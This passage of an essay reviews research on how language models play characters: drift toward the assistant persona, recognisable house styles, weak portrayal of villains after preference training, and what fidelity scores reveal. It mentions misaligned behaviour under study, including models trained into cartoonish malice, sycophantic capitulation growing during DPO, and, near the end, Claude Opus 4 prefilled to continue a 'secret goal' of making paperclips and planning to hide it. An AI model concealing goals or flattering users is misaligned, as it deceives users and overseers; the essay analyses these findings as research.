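where each z is a score measured in standard deviations. The formula for self-description contained the scores for all five traits and self-control, while the one for behaviour contained only the score for giving in to the user. For self-described agreeableness, β was 3.95, so a score one standard deviation higher, with the other five scores unchanged, multiplied the odds by e^3.95, or about 52. For giving in to the user, β was 0.03, which multiplies the odds by only 1.03. The models described themselves as much more agreeable and went on behaving almost exactly as before. With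 other wordings of the character, β for giving in ranged from −0.05 to 0.32, so at most there was a small effect.

It is debatable whether an agreeable person should give in, since someone can be warm and cooperative and still hold to a view about a moral dilemma. The models tested are also old. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were among the strongest, and Han, Kocielnik and colleagues left reasoning models to future research. The largest Qwen model matched the human direction in 82% of cases, the only result clearly above chance. In AgentPersonaBench, the leading models of 2026 usually acted on a character's traits. The gap between words and deeds is probably much narrower for a strong model with a detailed profile than for an older one with a list of adjectives.

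A model's default manners also show readily in its answers to a questionnaire. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues compared six base models with the chat models made from them. The chat models described themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic, and answered more consistently on five of six traits. Post-training evidently changes a model's self-description a good deal, which makes self-description a poor guide to how a character will act.

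### The risk-taker's phone case

A profile can also change behaviour that it should leave alone. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that describing a user as a risk-taker made models more likely to choose the bolder option in everyday matters with no obvious connection to risk, such as wallpaper and ringtones. For example, a model choosing a phone case for such a user might favour vivid tangerine over muted pewter. Across eight models, including GPT-5.5, the average shift was 43 percentage points compared with a profile of a cautious user.

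This could be reasonable guesswork, since the prompt said nothing about colour. Ren and colleagues therefore added a sentence about it and measured

S = | P(vivid | risk-seeking user) − P(vivid | cautious user) |

If a model picks the vivid case 70% of the time for the risk-taker and 40% for the cautious user, S is 0.3. Anything above 0.15 counted as a shift. When the prompt specified that the user liked either vivid or muted colours, at most 3.6% of the 477 test cases shifted in any of the five open models. When it specified that the user had no preference, 37.7% to 76.3% shifted, depending on the model. The paper calls the difference between these two results the neutrality gap.

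The test requires only that the choice stay the same when the attitude to risk changes. A user with no preference need not pick each colour half the time. The models often reported correctly that the user was indifferent, so they had not missed the sentence, but their choices still shifted.

Such shifts can distort an experiment that uses simulated people, because an irrelevant detail can change the measured effect. In one test, the model chose between a volatile and a stable investment fund, and the prompt said that the brochure colours were random. Changing the user from cautious to risk-seeking raised the probability of choosing the volatile fund by 95.0 percentage points when its brochure was vivid, but by only 69.5 points when it was muted.

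Ren and colleagues could trace the cause in the open models. Most of the unwanted shift arose when the model drew directly on the description of the user's attitude to risk while comparing the options. Blocking that access reduced the shift by 72% to 88%. But the model needs the same access to choose a risky investment for a risk-taker, and blocking all of it left only about 3% of the intended effect.

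The mixture of speakers is a natural explanation. A description of a risk-taker makes some kinds of people more probable, and if the training text associates risk-taking with loud tastes, those people will tend to like tangerine. Ren and colleagues report that the pull towards vivid options follows that of the base models, so at least this association seems to come from pretraining. Role-play depends on such associations, because a model that inferred nothing beyond Selene Orrick's profile would make her very dull. The model fails when it keeps inferring something the prompt has already settled.

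In these tests, however, the models mostly made choices for a described user rather than speaking as that person. A model might be better or worse at keeping traits distinct when it plays the character.

### Recognising the model behind the character

Voice is the hardest of these qualities to score, because a judge needs to know how the character should sound. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, avoid this problem by asking whether the text reveals who wrote it. They built a small social network where five chat models posted and commented as characters taken from Moltbook, a real social network for AI agents. The models were gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-32B, GLM-4-32B, Magistral Small and Gemma 4 31B. The paper calls them "base models", but all are chat models. Each character came with a name, a short biography and up to five earlier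 posts. The characters rotated among the models, so several models played the same character.

Using only the words and letter sequences in a single post or comment, a simple classifier identified the model 92% of the time and the character 32.6% of the time. For characters that weren't in its training data, it identified the model 90% of the time.

These two figures are not directly comparable, because there were five models to choose from and 43 characters. Random guessing would name the right model 20% of the time and the right character 2.3% of the time. Whether the model or the character is easier to identify depends on how the scores are adjusted for chance. The character was identified at 14 times the guessing rate and the model at 4.6 times, but with five options no classifier can do better than five times chance. As a share of the possible improvement over guessing, the model reaches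 90% and the character 31%.

In a second comparison, Roytburg and Ippolito averaged the texts from each pairing of model and character and found the most similar other pairing. In 92% of cases, it had the same model and a different character. This test also favours the model, because each pairing shares its model with up to 42 others and its character with only four. The effect is still strong, though, since a pairing chosen at random would have the same model only about 20% of the time.

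Pooling all of one agent's posts changes the results more. The table shows the percentage of agents whose model or character a classifier identified correctly, for each set of text features it could use.

| Features of the text | Model | Character |
|---|---|---|
| words and phrases | 80 | 73 |
| meaning | 79 | 83 |
| style, with topic largely removed | 76 | 22 |

With enough text, the character can be identified about as reliably as the model playing it, but mostly from what the character talks about. Style alone is still enough to identify the model, but it is a much weaker clue to the character. A judge that rewards relevant content could therefore score characters highly even if they all sound like the same writer.

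The source material may be part of the problem. Moltbook's members are AI agents, so their posts may have differed in topic but offered few distinct voices to imitate. Characters with distinctive voices, such as Hannibal Lecter or Yoda, would be a fairer test. Some of the five models also reason at length before they write, which can weaken a character's style.

However, a model with a recognizable style could still write distinct characters. Gemma's texts were among the two easiest to attribute to their model, at 98%, and its characters were also the easiest to tell apart, at 50.8%. Qwen's texts were harder to attribute, at 88%, and its characters were the hardest to tell apart, at 22.3%.

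The assistant persona does not fully explain a model's house style. GLM's typical phrases include "beautifully captures" and "resonates deeply", which sound like a flattering assistant, but Gemma's include "stop trying" and "just fancy", which do not. Roytburg and Ippolito show that each model gives its characters a style of its own. They did not compare these texts with the models' ordinary replies, so their results do not show whether that style comes from the assistant persona.

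### Who answers when the character fades?

Poor imitation can't fully explain drift, because a model that was simply bad at imitation would fail from the beginning and in various directions. The characters were at their best at the start, their losses mostly moved them towards the model's default manner, and repeating a profile brought some of the behaviour back.

A model could revert to its default persona simply because the profile loses influence as the conversation grows, since the default persona is how the model behaves without a profile. Leins and colleagues review evidence for this kind of fading, in which the opening instructions receive less of the model's attention as more text accumulates. They add that training rewards agreeable, expected replies, which may draw a model away from unusual characters.

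The conversation itself may also count as evidence for the Assistant. In the mixture of speakers, each exchange changes the odds between Lestat and the Assistant. Suppose, purely for illustration, that Lestat's profile makes him 1,000 times as probable as the Assistant at the outset, and that each exchange about recipes or travel is 1.5 times as probable if the Assistant is speaking. After n exchanges, the odds in Lestat's favour are

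1000 / 1.5ⁿ

and they fall below one at the eighteenth exchange. Each reply in the Assistant's manner also becomes part of the text that the model continues, which makes the next one more likely. This would explain why everyday requests wear a character's manner away sooner than interviews, in which Lestat keeps talking about being Lestat. It doesn't explain why interviews eventually wear it away as well, so the fading of the profile probably contributes. Text alone can hardly separate these two causes. Measurements inside the network, such as the Assistant Axis, which tracks how close a model is to its assistant persona, may do better.

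A recognisable style is not evidence for or against an agent with aims of its own. Novelists have habits that run through all their characters, but a typewriter with a bent key, which has no aims, also leaves its mark on every page. Aims would show in departures from character that achieve something, and no one has identified anything that the risk-taker's tangerine phone case achieves.

The social network provides a slightly better test, because attention is a plausible goal for an agent. Posts by gpt-oss-20b drew more comments than those of the other models, whichever character it played, and the same character received 23% fewer comments per post when Magistral Small wrote for it instead. Roytburg and Ippolito found that the content and length of the posts accounted for nearly all of the model's effect on comments. The other models commented on gpt-oss's posts about 50% more than chance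 in the first quarter of a run, but less than 30% more in the last. This lead should have grown if gpt-oss had been learning to attract attention, so the decline counts against a strategy that develops during the run, but not against one that training had already fixed.

In the most telling case, Gemma 3 27B was asked, while playing Lestat, for the most painful way to kill someone. It answered with relish when the question opened the conversation, but refused outright after 102 rounds of interview. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found the same trend in harmful requests generally. On the actor view, a performer with firm scruples should have refused at the start, since the request was just as harmful then. The delay is easier to explain as a gradual change in which character is speaking, though an agent indifferent to such requests would behave the same way.

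## Why are villains played worse than heroes?

Gemma, playing the vampire Lestat, ended up refusing to talk about killing, which was out of character. A model can also stay in a villain's role and still play it badly. Claude Opus 4.1, with reasoning switched on, acted out a scene from a fantasy novel in which Maeve, a queen and skilled manipulator, wants to get into the tower of Erawan, a cruel and suspicious king. In the novel, she tries to seduce him by taking on other women's shapes, and he turns her away. In the model's version, she calls him an "arrogant fool", he threatens to send her back in pieces, and they end up shouting at each other.

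An LLM judge deducted 16 points, including 5 for Maeve giving away the location of a key, the largest deduction, and 4 for Erawan telling her about his brother. GLM-4.6 wrote the same scene as a tense exchange of smiles and hints, and lost 8 points.

### Where the scores fall

The scene comes from Moral RolePlay, the benchmark that scores by deductions. Yi, Jiang and colleagues built it from novel scenes in CoSER and describe it in *Too Good to be Bad* (2025). Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the characters into four moral levels. Paragons include Jean Valjean, the reformed convict of *Les Misérables*. Next are flawed but good people, then egoists, who put their own interests first but don't necessarily wish anyone harm. Villains, such as the sadistic boy king Joffrey Baratheon, set out to hurt others. The test set has 800 characters, 200 at each level. The prompt describes the model as an expert actor.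 The table gives the average fidelity of 18 models from 2025 or earlier.

| Moral level | Fidelity | Change from the level above |
|---|---|---|
| Paragons | 3.21 | – |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 | −0.07 |
| Egoists | 2.71 | −0.43 |
| Villains | 2.62 | −0.09 |

Most of the drop in performance comes with egoists, characters who merely look after themselves, and performance falls only a little further for villains. If the models were only avoiding harmful content, it should have fallen far more for villains than for egoists. A shortage of examples in fiction does not seem to be the reason either, because egoists are common in novels and models still play them much worse than heroes. Before Yi and colleagues balanced the test set, egoists made up 27.5% of the characters in their scenes, slightly more than paragons, while villains made up just 2.6%.

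The pattern held whether the prompt said "you are" or "you are playing" the character. It also held in seven models that can run with or without reasoning, and reasoning made them portray egoists and villains very slightly worse. Dialogue length could complicate this result, because the scoring formula gives higher scores to characters who speak more often. If egoists had three fewer turns than flawed but good characters, that alone would explain the drop.

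### Open aggression in place of cunning

Yi and colleagues consider the shouting match typical of how models fail with villains. They suggest that safety training penalises deceptive language more heavily than ordinary aggression, so a model playing a villain falls back on aggression. That may be right, but the deductions also point to the assistant's habit of volunteering information, which undermines a scheming character. Maeve and Erawan both told each other things they should have kept to themselves. Cunning is also harder to write, because the model has to keep track of what each character knows and plan several lines ahead, whereas an insult only has to suit the current line.

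The benchmark's figures for individual traits support this account less than they seem to. Negative traits drew an average penalty of 3.41, compared with 3.23 for neutral traits and 3.16 for positive ones. Among villains, the penalties for hypocritical, deceitful and selfish characters were all above 3.5. But the penalty for loyal villains was even higher, at 3.74, although safety training doesn't discourage loyalty. Loyalty also drew a higher penalty than manipulativeness or cruelty at every level where they can be compared.

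Penalties vary even more between individual characters. Francis Begbie of *Trainspotting*, who is violent and impulsive, was among the easiest villains, with a penalty of 1.29, as expected if open aggression is easy for models to play. But John Beecham of *The Alienist*, who is also violent, was the hardest, at 3.88. Kate in *East of Eden* had a penalty of 3.70 and Lilith in *City of Glass* had one of 1.89, though they share four of their five listed traits (malicious, cruel, selfish and manipulative). Something about the particular character or scene must matter a great deal.

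Crude villainy also appears outside role-play. *Open Character Training* (2025) observes that when researchers make a model "evil" by training it on insecure computer code or altering its internal activity, the result often resembles a cartoon villain. In one example, GPT-4o responded to someone's marital troubles by recommending a hitman and calling it self-care. Training Llama 3.1 8B to have a malicious character produced subtler and more believable malice, though the evidence is anecdotal. Even a small chat model can apparently learn to be cunning, but it is unclear whether it already had the ability before this training.

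A model can also fail at playing a villain by making the character too gentle. In its marking guide for a game's antagonist, *RoleFUZZER* (2026) counts softening in tone when players appeal to the character, or showing remorse, as a partial departure from the role. It counts becoming the players' adviser as a complete departure.

### Good chatbots, poor villains

A model's skill at ordinary chat is a poor predictor of how well it plays villains. Yi and colleagues compared their villain scores with the Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks chatbots by users' votes. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 with reasoning shared first place in the Arena but came fourth and fourteenth as villains, while GLM-4.6 came tenth in the Arena and first as a villain. Across all 18 models, the rank correlation between the two sets of published scores is about −0.02, or effectively none. However, Yi and colleagues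 chose their models from the top of the Arena, so the comparison could easily miss a relationship that would show up across a wider range of models.

They also conclude that scores drop most for the most heavily aligned models, and cite Anthropic's Claude models as the main example. The figures don't support this well. Between flawed but good characters and egoists, Claude Opus 4.1's score fell by 0.45 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 0.48, both close to the average of 0.43. Qwen3-Max's fell by 0.65 and Grok 4's by 0.56. The ranking of models by alignment is also based on reputation rather than measurement, so it can't show whether alignment training causes the drop.

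### Changing only the morals

A villain like Joffrey differs from a hero like Jean Valjean in much more than morality. Jun and colleagues tried to isolate the moral difference with their 211 uniform profiles, which GPT-4o divided into 106 moral and 105 immoral characters. Human annotators checked a sample of these labels and agreed with 90% of them. CoSER's scenes have three characters each, and a scene counted as immoral if at least two of its characters were immoral.

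| Model | PersonaGym (of 5), moral | PersonaGym, immoral | CoSER (of 100), moral | CoSER, immoral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.64 | 4.29 | 24.88 | 18.88 |
| Qwen3-235B | 4.80 | 4.47 | 38.06 | 29.66 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 4.71 | 4.39 | 35.04 | 29.15 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 4.72 | 4.51 | 26.81 | 20.28 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.68 | 4.39 | 44.82 | 35.60 |

All ten gaps are statistically significant. PersonaGym's may be partly built in, because of its rubric on toxicity, which CoSER lacks.

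Jun and colleagues then had a language model rewrite each profile so that a moral character became immoral or the reverse, keeping the character's basic personal details and the profile's length and style. On CoSER, making moral characters immoral lowered Qwen3-235B's score by 22.17 points, while making immoral characters moral raised it by only 3.47. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the drop was 19.89 points and the gain was 1.79.

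The lopsidedness suggests that rewriting did some damage of its own. Qwen3-235B's newly immoral characters scored 15.89, barely half as much as the characters who had been immoral all along. A rough calculation can separate the two effects. Let m be the cost of being immoral and r the cost of having a rewritten profile, and assume that r is the same in both directions. For Qwen3-235B,

m + r = 22.17 and m − r = 3.47

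which gives m = 12.8 and r = 9.4. For DeepSeek-V3.2, m is 10.8 and r is 9.1. Both values of m are a little larger than the ordinary gaps in the table, so the effect of morality looks real, but it is only about half the size of the most dramatic drops.

Jun and colleagues found a similar effect when they changed only the goal in a moral character's profile, which lowered Qwen3-235B's score by 12.11 points. Some of that drop may come from incoherence, since a kind and honest person with a tyrant's ambitions is hard for anyone to play.

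Immorality in a character's goals and moral values caused the largest losses, while personality traits such as extraversion made little difference. A model can apparently play an outgoing villain as outgoing but fail to pursue his goals. This fits the scene at Erawan's tower, where both characters stayed angry but forgot their plans.

### Before and after preference training

None of this shows where the weakness comes from. The most informative experiment compares checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved at successive stages of training. Jun and colleagues had three published checkpoints of OLMo 3.1 32B act in CoSER's scenes. These were saved after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO, and after a final round of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The overall score averages ratings of fidelity, how human the characters seem, and how good the story is.

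| Checkpoint | Fidelity, moral | Fidelity, immoral | Gap in fidelity | Overall, moral | Overall, immoral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 15.88 | 13.44 | 2.44 (not significant) | 19.70 | 15.37 |
| DPO | 16.67 | 7.01 | 9.66 | 25.42 | 17.79 |
| Reinforcement learning | 15.24 | 7.58 | 7.66 | 26.81 | 20.28 |

During DPO, fidelity to immoral characters fell by almost half, while fidelity to moral ones rose slightly. Reinforcement learning did not reverse the fall. The overall score for immoral characters still rose at each stage because the stories improved, so that score alone would not have shown the loss of fidelity.

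Jun and colleagues acknowledge that immoral profiles contain more conflict, manipulation and harm, which may make them harder to play regardless of training. That could account for the original gap of 2.44 points, but it cannot explain the change after DPO, because the characters were equally hard to play before and after. The comparison covers only one family of models, however, and although the gap became significant after DPO, Jun and colleagues do not report testing whether the change in the gap was itself significant.

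They attribute the change to preference training's bias towards helpful, benign replies. The data from OLMo's DPO stage make this explanation less obvious. The developers' report, *Olmo 3* (2025), treats preference training mainly as a way to make the model more capable. In many of the pairs, the preferred reply simply came from a large model, Qwen3 32B, and the rejected one from a tiny model of the same family. The DPO data included safety examples, but so did the supervised fine-tuning data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reproduces the list of data, gives 10,957 examples from one safety dataset in supervised fine-tuning and 2,203 in DPO.

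The 32B model became much worse at playing immoral characters during DPO, but its score on the developers' safety tests also fell, from 92.1 after supervised fine-tuning to 88.9. Stricter handling of harmful requests is therefore unlikely to have caused the worse role-play.

A side effect of the training pairs is a more plausible explanation. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often a smaller OLMo 3 model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. The rate rose from 12% to 32% during DPO and stayed there through reinforcement learning, although the training pairs contained no clear examples of giving in. The large model that wrote many of the preferred replies was 22.5 times as likely to give in as the tiny model that wrote the rejected ones. DPO had passed on this difference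 between the two models, and when Blank and colleagues swapped the labels so that training favoured the tiny model's replies, the rate fell to 0.6%.

Something similar may have happened to OLMo's villains. If the large model is more accommodating than the tiny one, DPO would make OLMo more accommodating in general, and so worse at playing tyrants. It would also make OLMo worse at playing egoists, which fits the Moral RolePlay results better than avoidance of harmful content does. But Blank and colleagues did not test role-play, so the connection is a guess.

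### Does the judge prefer pleasant text?

GPT-4o judged all of Jun and colleagues' experiments, and it may be biased toward nice characters. They counter that such a judge should have lowered the scores of immoral characters when a change to decoding, the step that picks each token, made their immoral traits more prominent. Instead, the change recovered much of the lost fidelity, raising the score for immoral characters from 6.39 to 14.38 in Qwen3-8B and from 15.78 to 24.38 in Mistral Small. Jun and colleagues add that the gap depends on the stage of training, which a bias in the judge would not explain.

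Their answer rules out a judge that mainly rewards kindness, but not one with a milder preference that widens every gap by a few points, which could account for the whole 2.44-point gap found before DPO. Human raters also scored moral characters higher than immoral ones. On a five-point scale, they gave Qwen3-8B 3.19 for moral characters and 2.69 for immoral ones in CoSER's scenes, and Mistral Small 3.63 and 3.39. But only one person rated each sample, and people may prefer pleasant characters too.

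### Suppressed or erased?

Post-training could make a model worse at playing villains by erasing the ability or by suppressing it, which would leave the ability in place but make the model less likely to use it. The recovery at decoding time favours suppression, because it involved no further training, so Qwen3-8B must already have had what it needed to play a more faithful villain.

An instruction to stay in character was not enough to bring out this ability. When Jun and colleagues added one instead, Qwen3-8B's overall score for immoral characters rose only from 18.88 to 19.70, and its score for moral characters fell. Most of the menace missing before the decoding change seems to have been harmless, since a safety classifier flagged fewer than 0.7% of the immoral characters' lines after the change.

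The case for suppression is still incomplete. Jun and colleagues tested the decoding change on Qwen3-8B and Mistral Small but compared stages of training only in OLMo, so the ability they recovered may not be the one OLMo lost during DPO. Human raters also saw a smaller recovery than GPT-4o did. Their scores for immoral characters rose from 2.69 to 3.25 for Qwen3-8B, but only from 3.39 to 3.47 for Mistral Small.

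Research on removing unwanted behaviour offers another way to tell suppression from erasure. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) checks whether a behaviour returns after further training, either on the kind of data that first produced it or on several thousand unrelated reasoning problems. A return after the reasoning problems would be better evidence of suppression, because they could hardly have retaught the behaviour. Similarly, if OLMo regained its ability to play villains after further training on mathematics, DPO could not have erased that ability.

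Some evidence suggests that retraining can leave traces of a bad character. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a model that had become broadly malicious after training on insecure code. Further training on accurate health data reduced the activity of an internal feature associated with a toxic persona, but not to its original level.

### Dropping the role altogether

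In the scene at Erawan's tower, the model played its character badly but stayed in the role, whereas models sometimes drop the role altogether. In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) tested how chatbots respond to people in distress, some of whom also have delusions. A second model played the distressed person in 16-turn conversations. The closed-source models they tried in this role often broke character after a harmful reply from the chatbot and flagged the content instead of continuing. Aquilina and colleagues chose an open model, Qwen3.6-27B, after a colleague with clinical training judged its messages the most faithful to the personas.

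They mention this only to explain their choice and do not say how often it happened. The case is still useful because the model was not playing a villain. One of the personas was a 22-year-old barista whose relationship had just ended, and the harmful words came from the other speaker. A person in that state might well accept bad advice or be hurt by it, but would be unlikely to report it as a policy violation. Training that makes a model a safer assistant can therefore make it worse at playing victims as well as villains.

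## What can a fidelity score say about a simulator underneath?

A base model learns to simulate characters because it has to predict what people write. The chat model made from it plays villains badly but still plays many other characters convincingly. This might seem to support the weak claim, which is that the simulator survives post-training.

A high fidelity score is evidence of a simulator underneath only if a chat model that had lost the simulator would play characters noticeably worse. If post-training can make such a model play them equally well, we can't infer from a high score that the simulator is still there.

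### What each account predicts

The table compares the weak and strong claims with their rivals on the main results so far. The weak claim's rival is that post-training rebuilt role-play as a skill, and the strong claim's is that an agent with its own goals plays the characters.

| Result | Weak claim: the machinery survives | Rival: a rebuilt skill | Strong claim: a predictor without goals of its own | Rival: an agent behind the character |
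|---|---|---|---|---|
| High fidelity | yes, even for unusual characters | yes, for characters like those in training | yes | yes, while it suits the agent |
| Knowledge leaks | where a human author would also leak | where training rewarded answering | leaks without a purpose | careless leaks, or useful ones |
| Drift | towards whoever the conversation makes probable | towards the default that training rewarded | drift without a purpose | towards whatever serves the agent |
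| House style | faint when the profile is detailed | strong in every character | no clear prediction | no clear prediction |
| Villain deficit | a reluctance that other conditions can lift | a gap that lasts until training covers villains | a deficit without a purpose | a deficit where villainy would cost the agent something |

All four accounts predict high fidelity, so it is the least useful evidence for choosing between them. Knowledge leaks are only slightly more useful. Zhang's open models leaked about as much when they wrote as the author of a scene, which fits the weak claim, but a habit of answering questions could produce the same pattern. Drift toward the Assistant also has two possible explanations, because a long conversation about recipes makes the Assistant the most probable speaker, and the Assistant is also the default that training rewarded.

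Of the other two results, house style slightly favours a rebuilt skill, because a classifier could usually recognise the model behind a post, whichever character the model was playing. But that study covered only chat models, and their base versions might be just as recognisable. The villain deficit slightly favours the weak claim instead, because Jun and colleagues recovered some of the lost fidelity just by changing how the model picks its tokens.

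The strong claim and its rival differ mainly over whether the model has purposes of its own. None of these results shows the model breaking character in a way that clearly benefits it. This mildly supports the strong claim, but role-play benchmarks are not designed to catch such behavior.

### How much a high score is worth

Bayes' rule shows how little a high score should change anyone's mind. Let S be the hypothesis that the machinery survives, R the hypothesis that post-training rebuilt the skill, and H a high fidelity score. Then

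P(S | H) = P(S) · P(H | S) / [ P(S) · P(H | S) + P(R) · P(H | R) ]

In this invented example, P(S) and P(R) are both 0.5. A model gets a high score with probability 0.9 if the machinery survived and 0.8 if post-training rebuilt the skill. A high score then raises the probability of survival from 0.5 to 0.45/0.85, or about 0.53.

Suppose a model would pass a different test with probability 0.7 if the machinery survives and 0.1 if it doesn't. A pass would raise the probability that the machinery survives to 0.35/0.40, or about 0.88. This test is harder to pass even for a model with intact machinery, but it is far more informative because the strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two probabilities. That ratio is 7 for this test and only 1.125 for the fidelity score. It would take about 17 independent high scores to provide as much evidence as one pass, and scores on different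 role-play benchmarks are far from independent, since the same training can raise all of them.

A low fidelity score would be more informative than a high one. With the same numbers, it would reduce the probability of survival to 0.33.

The 0.8 is the most debatable of these numbers. Someone who thought a rebuilt skill would earn a high score only 40% of the time would end up at 0.69 after seeing a high score. The figure is set high because researchers have repeatedly raised fidelity scores by training for them.

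### Training for the score

*Character-R1* trained a model with reinforcement learning on just 650 samples from CharacterBench. Before replying, the model had to pick which of ten aspects of the character, such as knowledge, style and worldview, mattered most at that moment, and describe them. It earned rewards for picking the same aspects as a reference answer, and for writing a description and a reply that shared words with the reference versions.

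On CharacterBench, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's average from 3.73 to 3.83 out of 5, and Llama 3.2 3B's from 3.68 to 3.80. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 3.79. The Llama model probably scored higher than Gemini 3 Pro because it had learned what this benchmark rewards, not because it simulates people better. But the gain was not entirely specific to CharacterBench, since Qwen's score also rose from 0.727 to 0.769 out of 1 on SocialBench, which supplied none of the training samples.

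Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, trained for consistency over whole conversations. Their model, Llama 3.1 8B, played a patient talking to a therapist, a student with a fixed learning style, or a partner in casual conversation. Without the training, simulated patients tended to recover from depression within a few turns. Abdulhai and colleagues scored a conversation as

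C = (1/T) · Σₜ J(P, rₜ)

where T is the number of lines the character speaks, P is the profile, and J is 1 if an LLM judge finds the line rₜ consistent with the profile and 0 otherwise. Rewarding the model for consistent lines raised C by 58.5% for the conversation partner, 20.6% for the student and 37.6% for the patient.

These gains are hard to interpret because the model was trained on the main measure used to judge it. The model could raise its score by saying less, since a line that reveals nothing about the patient cannot contradict the profile. A simulated patient whom no therapist could help would also score perfectly. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may penalise justified changes of tone or opinion. However, human raters who checked ten conversations did find the trained model more consistent.

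Song and colleagues were more careful when they trained a model to follow a character's development through a novel. They point out that their benchmark's scoring rubric can also serve as a reward without further annotation. To limit the circularity, they used different judges for the reward and the evaluation, and left one measure out of the reward. That measure, which tracks whether answers develop in the right direction from phase to phase, was the one that improved according to only one of three judges. *CRPO* (2026) adds another method of this kind, with separate rewards for the task and for style.

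Such training can also fail. In *Do Personality-Tuned LLMs Make Better Social Agents?*, Krabbe and Shi (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Ministral-8B on about 582,000 examples labelled with Myers-Briggs personality types, most of them posts from online forums. The models then wrote dialogues between speakers of given types, and three LLM judges tried to identify the types. The judges correctly identified speakers as extraverts or introverts 59.6% of the time for the untuned Ministral, but only 46.2% and 44.9% of the time for its two tuned versions, which is below the 50% expected from a coin toss. Qwen also got worse after tuning.

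The training data were probably part of the problem. One speaker followed sharp criticism with "Love you lots!", which suits a forum better than a workplace. The judges also disagreed too often for firm conclusions, especially about whether a speaker was "intuitive" or "sensing". But the failure shows that fidelity depends on the right kind of training, and more text by people with a given personality isn't enough.

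None of these experiments quite justifies the probability of 0.8. They all started from chat models that could already play characters, so they show that training can improve a score, but not that it could produce a good performer without the underlying simulator. To estimate that probability, researchers would need to give role-play training to a model that had never learned to simulate people, perhaps one pretrained on text with very few people in it.

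### Role-play in ordinary post-training

Testing only general chat models, rather than role-play specialists, may not avoid the problem, because general models may also have had role-play training. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a report on an Nvidia model, lists role-playing among the subjects of the model's supervised fine-tuning, along with mathematics, coding, creative writing and safety. Other developers also include role-playing in their training.

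The report describes millions of general chat examples in which other chat models, mainly gpt-oss-120b, generated most of the replies. A model trained on such data may play a character well by imitating another chat model's performance, and a benchmark cannot distinguish that from the model having a simulator of its own.

Earlier results in which general models such as Claude 3 Opus beat models built for role-play therefore need a more cautious reading. They suggest that playing characters comparatively well takes no training beyond what general models get. That training may include a good deal of role-play, so the results don't show that specialised training is unnecessary.

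### Role-play without a better teacher

The best argument that the ability was there all along comes from Lu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Superpositions of All Characters*. They worked at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, and could therefore do something outsiders usually can't. They prepared versions of Qwen-Chat without the role-play data that normally formed part of its fine-tuning. Their method, Ditto, then had each model teach itself:

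1. Collect Wikipedia articles on some 3,900 characters.
2. Have the model write questions that a given character could answer and others that the character could not, such as a question about *Family Guy* for Alice in Wonderland.
3. Have the model answer as the character, with the article in its prompt.
4. Fine-tune the model on these conversations with the article removed, leaving only a short introduction such as "You are Edward III of England, king of England."

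No stronger model supplied the training conversations. Lu and colleagues then tested the models on 100 other characters, using GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. For the identity score, the judge read a conversation and picked the character from four candidates, so random guessing would score about 0.25. For the knowledge score, it checked the answers against the facts and rated them from 1 to 10.

| Size of Qwen-Chat | Identity, before | Identity, after | Knowledge, before | Knowledge, after |
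|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion parameters | 0.60 | 0.78 | 3.13 | 3.81 |
| 7 billion | 0.52 | 0.82 | 3.87 | 4.97 |
| 14 billion | 0.52 | 0.90 | 4.15 | 6.03 |
| 72 billion | 0.54 | 0.90 | 4.92 | 6.64 |

Before fine-tuning, the largest model was no easier to recognise in character than the smallest, although it contained much more knowledge. Its knowledge score rose from 4.92 to 6.64 after fine-tuning. The facts about the test characters could not have come from the training conversations, because none of those characters appeared in them. This suggests that the model already contained many of these facts but had not used them when playing the character.

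Lu and colleagues also trained each model on conversations written by the others. On identity, every model did better than the conversations it learned from, even when a weaker model had written them. On knowledge, each model was limited by its own capacity. The smallest gained little from the largest one's conversations, while the largest, trained on the smallest one's, did about as well as the 7-billion-parameter model trained on its own. It is easier to explain how a model could outperform the weaker one it learned from if the ability was still there before role-play training than if that training had to build it.

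The case has gaps. All the models were chat models, so they could have learned to answer as a character from general instruction tuning, without a surviving simulator. A model can also know the facts of Edward III's life without being able to simulate him, and a judge choosing among four candidates could often recognise him from those facts alone. It seems fair to treat the results as twice as probable on the weak claim as on its rival, which would raise a probability of 0.5 to about 0.67, well above the 0.53 for a high score but short of the 0.88 for the imagined test.

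### Why the strong claim stays open

Even if further evidence established the weak claim beyond doubt, the strong claim would need separate support, because an agent with goals of its own could use the surviving machinery to play its characters. It would have good reason to, since the machinery already exists and works well. Its Lestat could match a pure simulator's word for word, and both would then receive the same fidelity score.

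If the strong claim requires the weak one, the relation between them is

P(strong) = P(weak) · P(no agent | weak)

Someone might think there is an even chance that an agent uses the machinery if it survives. Raising their probability for the weak claim from 0.53 to 0.88 then raises their probability for the strong claim from about 0.26 to 0.44. Certainty about the weak claim would raise it only to 0.5. To go higher, they need evidence about whether an agent uses the surviving machinery, and fidelity scores provide almost none.

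Asking the model about its goals does not solve the problem either. *The persona selection model* describes an example in which researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with the words "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips", planned how to keep this goal hidden, and gave the user a harmless answer. This is better explained as the model continuing the text in the role of a scheming AI than as it revealing a real goal, because an AI that wants to make paperclips is a stock example in writing about AI takeover, and nothing in Claude's post-training is likely to have rewarded that goal. A model could make this kind of confession in character whether or not it had a real hidden goal.

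### What a better test would need

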